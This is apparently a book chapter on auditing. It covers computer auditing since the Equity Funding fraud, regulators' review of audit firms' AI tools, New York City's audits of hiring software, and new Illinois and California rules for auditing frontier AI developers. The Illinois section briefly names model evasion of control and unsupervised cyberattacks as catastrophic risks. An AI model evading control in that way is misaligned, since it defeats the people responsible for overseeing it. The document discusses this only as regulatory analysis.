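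A company's managers prepare its financial statements. An outside auditor then gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. An error is material if it is large enough to affect an investor's decisions. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is not a guarantee that every entry is right or that nobody has committed fraud.

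### Around the computer and through it

Suppose a computer calculates the pay of 5,000 employees. An auditor who *audits around* the computer picks 50 timesheets, works out the pay by hand and compares the answers with the payslips. This takes no knowledge of programming, and 50 correct payslips are decent evidence that the program handles ordinary cases. But the auditor could easily miss a fault that affects only people who change jobs in the middle of a month, and cannot learn from the payslips who could alter the program next week.

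An auditor who *audits through* the computer tests the program and the controls around it. Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), a summary of an accounting firm's manual, lists several techniques, including:

- test data, which are invented transactions with known right answers, some of which the program ought to reject;
- parallel simulation, in which the auditor runs the company's real data through a separate program and compares the results;
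- an integrated test facility, a fictitious branch or company inside the live system, whose transactions the auditor follows;
- generalized audit software, which reads the company's files directly, so that the auditor can add up totals, draw samples or look for duplicates without relying on the company's printouts.

### The Equity Funding fraud

Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold a package of mutual fund shares and life insurance. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, borrow $400 against them and use the loan to pay the first insurance premium. In March 1973 a former employee, Ronald Secrist, revealed that many of Equity Funding's insurance policies did not exist. The company filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

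The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main American body for accountants, asked a special committee whether auditing standards needed to change. The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) found that about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion in life insurance on Equity Funding's books at the end of 1972 was fictitious.

Equity Funding raised cash from its fake policies through reinsurance, the normal practice of passing policies on to other insurers. In a policy's first year, the reinsurer paid Equity Funding about 80% of the premium. From the second year, Equity Funding had to send the premium to the reinsurer, and because a fake policy had no customer, the company had to find that money itself. A fake policy with a $100 premium brought in $80 and then cost about $100 a year later. Ignoring fees and canceled policies, the company needed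 one and a quarter new fake policies to pay for each old one, so the fraud had to grow.

The computer had a limited part in this. Staff made the main false entries by hand, as ordinary bookkeeping. They had begun inventing loans to customers as early as 1964. But in 1972 they used the computer to rebuild the year's journals, policy files and ledger, which spread the fake policies over the year instead of leaving them in one suspicious batch. When the auditors needed a list of customer loans, staff had the computer print the genuine loans several times, until the total matched the ledger. To hide the repetition, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Clerks could have produced the same records by hand, but with an enormous amount of work. The committee called the scheme a "computer-assisted fraud".

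Other deceptions needed no computer. If the auditors picked a fake policy to examine, staff forged an application and a medical report. The company also rented an office in Chicago under a name like a real bank's, to intercept the letter in which the auditors would ask the bank to confirm $24 million of bonds. The auditors forgot to mail the letter, and the conspirators panicked when it did not arrive.

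The committee concluded that customary audit procedures, if properly applied, would have given a reasonable degree of assurance of detecting the fraud. Auditors did not need to know computer techniques to uncover it, and the committee recommended no new standards for computerized records.

This verdict was convenient for a profession facing lawsuits, and the committee did not look into what Equity Funding's auditors had done. Even so, much of the verdict is persuasive. A list with names and full loan numbers would have exposed the duplicates, and in May 1975 a jury convicted three of the accountants involved. The committee also admitted that ordinary procedures might not have caught some fictitious assets, such as debts owed by foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled.

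The committee's remedy for the false loan list weakens the claim that computer knowledge was unnecessary. The committee thought the auditor should control how the list was made. An auditor could do this by hand, but would usually need to run a program for a large file. The AICPA itself stated that auditors who relied on a client's program would have to test it and would need proper training to do so.

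### Why a modest computer fraud made a specialty grow

Much of the publicity described Equity Funding as a computer fraud, which gave specialists a famous example to use when they asked for staff and money. They also had a good argument, because the auditors had accepted a printout from the people they were supposed to be checking, and any auditor who could not read a client's files had to rely on the client in the same way.

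The specialty was already forming, however, and the Equity Funding scandal probably only sped it up. A group of computer auditors had founded the EDP (electronic data processing) Auditors Association in 1969. Touche Ross first issued its full manual in September 1972, six months before the scandal, and used it to train auditors who had only 50 hours of instruction in basic computing and the firm's audit software.

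In December 1974, before the special committee reported, the AICPA issued its first auditing standard on computerized records, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3. It required auditors to consider the computer when evaluating a client's internal controls. It distinguished *general controls*, which cover the whole installation, such as limits on who may change a program, from *application controls* within one program, such as a check that rejects a payment to an unknown supplier.

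Practice lagged well behind. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members work inside the organizations they check, commissioned a study with a $500,000 grant from IBM. *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), an account of the results in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, describes a survey of 500 American organizations, of which 283 replied, and visits to 45 organizations in North America, Europe and Japan. The study found that internal auditors too often audited around the computer, checking its inputs and outputs but not its processing. Nearly every organization contacted treated computer auditing as a specialty, although most kept their main records on computers. Most of the available tools were inadequate even for simple systems that processed transactions in batches. The researchers had chosen which organizations to visit for their promising methods, so ordinary practice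 was probably worse.

Auditors who did examine programs could find serious faults. EDP Analyzer describes cases that the General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, had published. A Veterans Administration program that paid training allowances accepted incomplete records and filled the gaps with standard values, which led to overpayments of about $700,000. An Army program chose which depot would ship an item overseas without first checking the nearest one, which added an estimated $900,000 a year in costs. These errors could be detected without advanced mathematics by comparing each program's rule with what its users wanted.

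The auditors' record on crime was less impressive. The office identified 69 computer crimes in federal agencies and studied 12 in depth. In five of the 12, auditors had never reviewed the system's controls. Audits or special reviews had uncovered 13 of the other 57.

### The CISA credential and the 2002 law

In 1978 the EDP Auditors Association, later renamed ISACA, created the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) credential, and it held the first exam in 1981. Candidates take a multiple-choice test and normally need five years of relevant work, though education can replace part of that. The exam does not require them to find a fault in a real system, but the experience requirement makes it more likely that they have tried to do so. Unlike clinical informatics, the specialty is open to people not qualified in the main profession, so a computer scientist can join without becoming an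 accountant.

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the specialists hard to do without. The Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Most of the controls run on or depend on software, so an auditor can hardly give that opinion without testing the software. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors.

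On a typical large audit, the work goes roughly like this:

1. While planning, the audit team identifies the systems that produce important figures and decides whether it needs a specialist.
2. The specialist tests the general controls. Who can log in as an administrator? Does someone other than the programmer approve each change?
3. The specialist tests the automated checks and calculations that matter for the accounts.
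4. The team uses the results to decide how much it can rely on the system. If the controls are weak, it tests more transactions directly.

If the general controls are good, a specialist may need to test an automated calculation only once for each type of transaction. An ordinary program that calculates interest correctly will keep doing so unless someone changes it, and the general controls cover changes. This shortcut makes it affordable to audit very large systems, but it does not work for a language model that can give different answers to the same question.

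The accountant in charge no longer has to know how to carry out these tests. Under PCAOB standards, they must know enough to explain the objectives to the specialist, decide whether the specialist's procedures meet them and evaluate the results. Lawyers who rely on a statistician to check a document search divide the work in a similar way, but no rule describes the division so clearly.

The specialists do find real problems. In 2011 Ernst & Young (EY), the Post Office's auditor, warned the Post Office's management about weaknesses in how Fujitsu controlled changes to Horizon and access by powerful users. The High Court condemned a similar fault eight years later. But EY's job was to give an opinion on the Post Office's accounts, in which a £25,000 shortfall at one branch was immaterial. Subpostmasters on trial did not hear of the warning.

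There is also some statistical evidence that auditors' findings on computer controls are meaningful. In 2012 Chan Li and colleagues found that companies with reported weaknesses in these controls made less accurate earnings forecasts. Such companies may be badly run in other ways too, so the weak controls may not be the cause.

Computer auditing has been a specialty for decades, but not every audit team asks its specialists for help, and some teams still make the mistake that Equity Funding's staff exploited. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticized auditors for using a report from a client's system without testing whether it was accurate and complete.

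### The 2024 CPA exam

American accountants qualify by passing the Uniform CPA Examination. Until the end of 2023 every candidate took the same four sections, one of which included information technology. Since January 2024 candidates have taken three core sections, on auditing, financial accounting, and tax and regulation, and have chosen a fourth from three options:

- business analysis and reporting;
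- tax compliance and planning;
- information systems and controls (ISC), which covers data management, security and reports on the controls of outside service providers.

The core sections also cover technology, so nobody can avoid it entirely. But everyone who passes gets the same license, and a new accountant who chose tax may audit a bank's computer systems.

ISC appears to have attracted the fewest candidates of the three in the first year. Judging by the 2024 pass rates, candidates had little reason to choose it over tax. Roughly three quarters passed the tax option, compared with fewer than 60% for ISC and under 40% for business analysis, though the groups may have differed in ability, so these rates do not measure difficulty alone. Computer auditing is now a recognized part of the accountancy exam, but only a minority of candidates study it in depth. It is too early to know whether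 accountants who took ISC catch more faults.

### Six firms and their own tools

Auditors increasingly use software to examine a client's records, since it can catch fraud that a small sample would probably miss. Suppose 200 of a company's 200,000 invoices are fake. A random sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. A tool that examines every invoice and finds half of the fakes would flag 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of genuine invoices, the auditors have to check about 2,000 false alarms. Whether the tool is worth using depends on the share of fakes it misses and the share of genuine invoices it flags. Auditors who don't know these error rates may dismiss correct flags or trust a clean result too much.

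In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, asked the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approved and monitored such tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) gives the results.

| Stage | What the FRC found |
|---|---|
| Before use | All six tested whether tools worked as intended, for example by comparing outputs with expected results or reviewing the code |
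| Known limits | Two recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form, while others left this to training and guidance |
| Older tools | Some firms had never put certain older tools through the formal process |
| Tools made for one audit | Most firms had the audit team check its own tool, though some forms read as if this were optional |
| After approval | Most retested a tool when it changed, and one also required a retest every three years |
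| Effect on audit quality | No firm formally measured it |

The firms counted how many teams used their most popular tools, and their usual reason was to manage software licenses. One firm set usage targets, which could encourage teams to use a tool even when it doesn't help.

The FRC reports that the firms wanted to develop their monitoring, and that their investigations into the causes of poor audits sometimes identified the use of tools. Because these investigations start with poor audits, they cannot show how often a tool helped, or how often it missed something that nobody has discovered.

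The finding covered automated tools of every kind, although Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) presented it as being about AI. Firms were only beginning to build AI into these tools, and generative AI was then limited to aids such as chatbots. The review relied on documents, meetings and a small sample of tools, so it describes how firms checked their software but does not measure its accuracy.

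Measuring the effect is hard because auditors rarely learn what they missed, and a fraud may surface years later or never. But a firm could plant known errors in copies of old ledgers and count how many the tool and the team find together, much as researchers planted wrong suggestions on mammograms. It could also have some teams work without the tool and let an independent reviewer compare the audits. The six firms have far more money and data than a small hospital has for testing a sepsis model, so a lack of resources is a poor reason not to run these tests.

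The problem may grow as more auditors write their own software. *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026) describes the firm as turning auditors into AI developers. If each team also approves the tools it builds, the person checking a tool may be the one who wants to use it.

### Guidance on generative and agentic AI

Alongside the 2025 review, the FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audits, which works through a hypothetical tool and explains what auditors should document. A second document, published in March 2026, covers generative AI and "agentic" systems, which carry out several steps toward a goal with some independence. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator.

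The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to an audit into three kinds. The AI tool's output may be wrong. The auditor may misuse correct output, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them. Or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when everyone follows it correctly.

Firms can reduce the risk of wrong output through the system's design, testing before approval, staff training and human review. They may rely more on one of these and less on another, so a tool that consistently does well in tests may need less review. The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch a material misstatement. This is sensible in principle, but a firm cannot make that comparison without knowing how the tool affects its audits,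 and in 2024 none of the six firms was measuring this.

Firms usually cannot inspect a language model's training data, because the vendor may not share them. The guidance still allows firms to use such a tool, but says they should take this into account when considering how much testing it needs. It also asks firms to approve a tool for a particular use, since a model that summarizes leases well may be poor at judging a company's controls. Vendors update their models, so firms should control when a new version reaches audit teams. These measures address the weaknesses of the one-time test well, but the guidance lets each firm decide how much to test and sets no maximum error rate.

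The firms helped shape this advice. According to FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, it came out of the regulator's technology working group, whose earlier guidance had drawn on experts from across the profession. The firms' involvement makes the advice more practical and perhaps less demanding. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026), from the accountants' institute for England and Wales, warns that the guidance takes time to digest and suggests starting with the worked examples.

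### What inspectors have found since

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), which covers 116 inspections in the year to spring 2026, reports limited use of generative AI on audits. Older kinds of AI, such as tools that score transactions for risk or match invoices to evidence, were increasingly common. Some firms had begun to use generative AI for audit procedures and documentation, and the regulator plans to review how the largest firms control it.

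The inspectors judged that 79% of the audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. The most frequent problems were in auditors' work on revenue and on whether assets had lost value, work that often requires them to challenge managers' assumptions. None of these figures separates audits that used a particular tool from those that did not. The FRC could collect the data for such a comparison, since its inspectors already review audits in detail and could record which tools each team used.

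There is less American evidence. In July 2024 PCAOB staff reported, after talking to firms, that auditors mostly used generative AI for administrative work and research. New PCAOB rules on analyzing electronic data with software apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. They cover matters such as data reliability and how to investigate flagged items, but do not require a measured error rate for the tool. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board found continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. Better tools may have contributed, but so may better training or closer supervision. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting while doing only part of an auditor's job.

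The firms also have a commercial reason to talk up their technology. In November 2026 the UK regulator, the FRC, published advice on staying independent of clients while using AI and other technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). An auditor who sells a client advice based on the audit software may later have to judge the results of that advice. The regulator told firms not to overhype their AI to sell additional services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

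## New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of some hiring software, although no profession had agreed on how to do such an audit or who was qualified to do it. Financial auditors, by contrast, had exams, standards and inspectors long before regulators asked how they tested their AI tools.

### Two audits before the law

Employers use hiring software to score résumés, rank applicants or grade recorded interviews. Most lease it from a vendor. Before the city required audits, some vendors chose to hire auditors and negotiated with them how much they would see.

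Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares two of these audits. HireVue hired a consulting firm, ORCAA, which read the documentation for one assessment and discussed possible improvements with staff and outsiders. ORCAA did not analyze HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release, according to Brookings, and required readers to accept a nondisclosure agreement before they could see the audit.

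A rival vendor, Pymetrics, gave researchers at Northeastern University its documentation, data and source code. They examined seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients, without telling Pymetrics in advance what they would look for. They kept the right to publish but did not disclose bias figures for the finished models.

Both audits concluded that the vendor met a legal standard for nondiscrimination, so a customer who read only the conclusions could not have told which audit was thorough. Brookings notes that the academics had other income, while ORCAA depended on its clients for income. Two audits are too few to show that this explains the difference in thoroughness.

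### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's final rules, that is true only if the employer:

- relies on the software's output alone;
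- gives the output more weight than any other factor; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is therefore outside the law.

An employer covered by the law needs an independent audit of its hiring software that is no more than a year old. It must publish a summary with the number of applicants, the selection rates and the "impact ratios" for each sex, each race or ethnicity category, and each combination of the two. It must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the software. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of violation counts separately.

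The rules on auditors deal almost entirely with conflicts of interest. People cannot audit a tool if they helped to build, sell or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Auditors must be capable of impartial judgment, but they need no license, exam or training in statistics. The city does not approve auditors, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the rules. The rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

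### The impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software selects 80 men (40%) and 56 women (28%). The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the highest group selection rate, or 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

American employers usually compare this figure with 0.8 because of the *four-fifths rule*. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues stress in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, though it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

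The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the city's worked example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids meaningless figures but leaves some of the smallest minorities without a figure.

For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92, and this is the only ratio the law requires. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43.

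Combining data from several jobs can hide a difference too:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs together | 180 of 600 (30%) | 168 of 600 (28%) | 0.93 |

Women do worse than men when applying for either job, but more of them apply for the one that is easier to get. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the city's worked example appears to merge data in this way across jobs and even across employers.

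### Whether the software picks good workers

Calculating an impact ratio requires no data on how well anyone does the job, so the ratio does not show whether a hiring test is useful. A program that chose applicants by lottery would be useless, but its ratio would be close to 1 for every large group. A program with a ratio of 0.70 might be measuring a skill that the job requires.

Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study work and design tests for employers, already knew how to find that out. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under those guidelines, a low ratio is a reason to investigate further, and an employer whose test has an adverse impact is generally expected to show that the test is valid for the job. The psychologists' professional society publishes principles for doing this, and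 in 2023 it issued guidance that applies much the same standards to AI-based assessments. The 1986 guidelines on computerized psychological tests had called for similar evidence.

One common method has four steps:

1. Psychologists study the job and decide how to measure good performance, for example by sales or supervisors' ratings.
2. They record each applicant's test score.
3. Months later, they measure how well the people who were hired are doing.
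4. They calculate how closely scores and performance are related, and whether the relationship is similar for different groups.

Checking whether hiring software predicts job performance is harder than calculating a ratio. Rejected applicants have no job performance to measure, supervisors' ratings can be biased, and a small employer may hire too few people for a meaningful result. A vendor with many customers could pool their data, though only for jobs that are similar enough.

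The city's rules cite the section of the 1978 guidelines that contains the ratio, but they do not require evidence of validity. A narrow test was defensible because the law was meant to expose bias. But Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the basic civil rights question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. An employer could comply fully with Local Law 144 without finding out whether its software does this.

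### Who posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Only 11 had posted both.

Nobody can tell from outside how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer without one might not use such software, might have decided that its software is not covered, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see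 notices sent only to applicants.

When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several companies put their audits aside after the final rules of April 2023 clarified how much weight a score must have for the law to apply. The companies reasoned that people were involved enough in their decisions. One employer in the Cornell study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

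Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. A year of daily fines would total at most $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination suit. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

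### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 published reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this result conflicts less with the Cornell figure than it seems to, but it shows that some employers publish unfavorable results.

The quality of the audits was poor. About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the city allows when there are too few records of real applicants. The city set no requirements for test data, to leave room for best practices to develop. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the ratios they calculated could not show how the software treats anyone.

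Of the audits, 54% reported at least one ratio above 1. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Auditors evidently disagreed about which group's rate to divide by. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants beside it.

Missing information was an even bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If the software selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.90. But if it also rejected 20 women who did not give their sex, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under similar worst-case assumptions, and 28% under a milder assumption. The city does not let auditors infer an applicant's missing race or sex.

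One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, a firm that audits hiring software.

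The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. It also took the 32 companies from lists of those that had already published audits, so its check could not have caught an employer that ignored the law entirely.

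The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violators without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using, so relying on complaints leaves much of the original weakness in place.

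The department has since become more aggressive in general, but there are still few public signs of tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 itself. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

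### The case for a weak first law

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it has made some initial progress. It created a market for auditors and put information about hiring software on the public record. It may also have made employers consider what their tools do. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others avoiding them. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because people discriminate too and the law does not require audits of their hiring decisions.

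A small market for these audits appeared. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. They found 25 reports from 2023 and 19 from the first ten months of 2024. Only 13 of the 25 were followed by a new report in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that the employer uses the tool. The researchers may have missed some reports, but there is no sign of growth in these numbers.

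There is little sign that methods improved either. Almost all of the 2024 successor audits used the same auditor and type of data as the year before. One auditing firm, Eticas, built software to automate the required tests. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that this work exposed problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. The city invited auditors to go beyond the minimum, but employers had no legal reason to pay for more. The available data end in November 2024, so they don't show whether methods improved later.

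The defenders have a stronger argument about the public record. Outsiders discovered the random scores and impossible ratios because employers had to publish their results, whereas HireVue had been able to put its voluntary audit behind a nondisclosure agreement. But the city keeps no central collection of the audits, so researchers spent hundreds of hours assembling one themselves, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

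## Who may audit frontier AI developers

New York City required auditors of hiring software to be independent, but not to be qualified. Illinois and California have since written rules for AI auditors that cover both independence and qualifications, although neither state requires an exam. Many of the new rules concern *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

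Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US state law to require audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. From January 1, 2028, developers of such models must hire an outside auditor every year if their group revenue exceeded $500 million the year before.

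### What an Illinois auditor checks

The auditor determines whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

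The developer writes its own framework. It must describe how it defines dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies, but the Act doesn't set a minimum for either. A company with a weak framework could pass an honest audit. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, that the model scored 55%, and that the right managers approved its release. But nothing in the Act clearly requires the auditor to find out whether 60% is a safe limit or whether the test predicts what a terrorist could do with the model.

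Two provisions could broaden the audit. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and the ban on false statements gives the auditor a reason to check whether its public claims about risk are true. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Accountants already use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules contain nothing about testing a language model, and the Act doesn't specify how to adapt them. Few people know both auditing standards and model safety, so audit teams will probably include accountants and model testers, much as financial auditors already bring in computer-audit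 specialists.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official approves the choice. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The Act does not expressly stop a firm from auditing a framework it helped write. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Cybergenetics offered similar terms to the defense expert in *State v. Pickett*, who would have needed years to read the company's DNA software that way. Because the Act refers only to materials, an auditor who wants to run tests on a model or interview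 its engineers would have to argue that the right covers this.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and any conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that state officials have no explicit right to the full report either, so they could end up seeing only what the developer publishes.

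### California's register and its verification organizations

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One controls who may sell certain audits, and the other lets the state recognize organizations with greater expertise. Neither requires a developer to buy an audit.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text of the first law, which requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those in Illinois, so a firm that audits a framework for Illinois may well need to register in California too.

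To register, auditors must list the laws they audit under, their certifications and the standards they apply. They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. They don't have to prove the claim, but a customer or researcher can read the explanation, except for any trade secrets. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job at the company while working on the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the final law does not include this restriction.

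Licensed accountants must register, but unlike other auditors, they can satisfy the law's detailed rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This spares accountants a second set of similar rules, but it also means that a board experienced in disputes over company accounts might have to decide whether an accountant properly audited safeguards against biological weapons.

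The second law, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations". The enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) puts the same agency in charge. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for removing them. Applicants must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but their employers have an interest in lenient criteria.

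The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. An early draft would have given developers a strong reason to use it, because courts would have presumed that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to hire a verification organization, but an injured person does not have to rebut a presumption based on a certificate that may rest on a poor test.

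| | Illinois audit | California register | California verification organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key date | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| Must a developer hire one? | Yes, every year, if large enough | No, but anyone hired for a covered audit must be registered | No |
| Who judges competence in advance? | The developer | Nobody, though the agency can remove an auditor later | The agency |
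| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's details and methods | A yearly report to the state on methods and funding |

Under California's register, the audit report goes to the company that paid for it. Unlike New York City's law on hiring software, the California law does not require anyone to publish the results.

### Virginia, the White House and Congress

Virginia is considering whether to license verification organizations. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required that commission to study whether a framework for them was feasible, what it would cost, and whether measurable indicators of risk exist. If the commission favored a framework, it was also to study licensing. The governor approved the bill, HB 797, on April 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework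 for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026.

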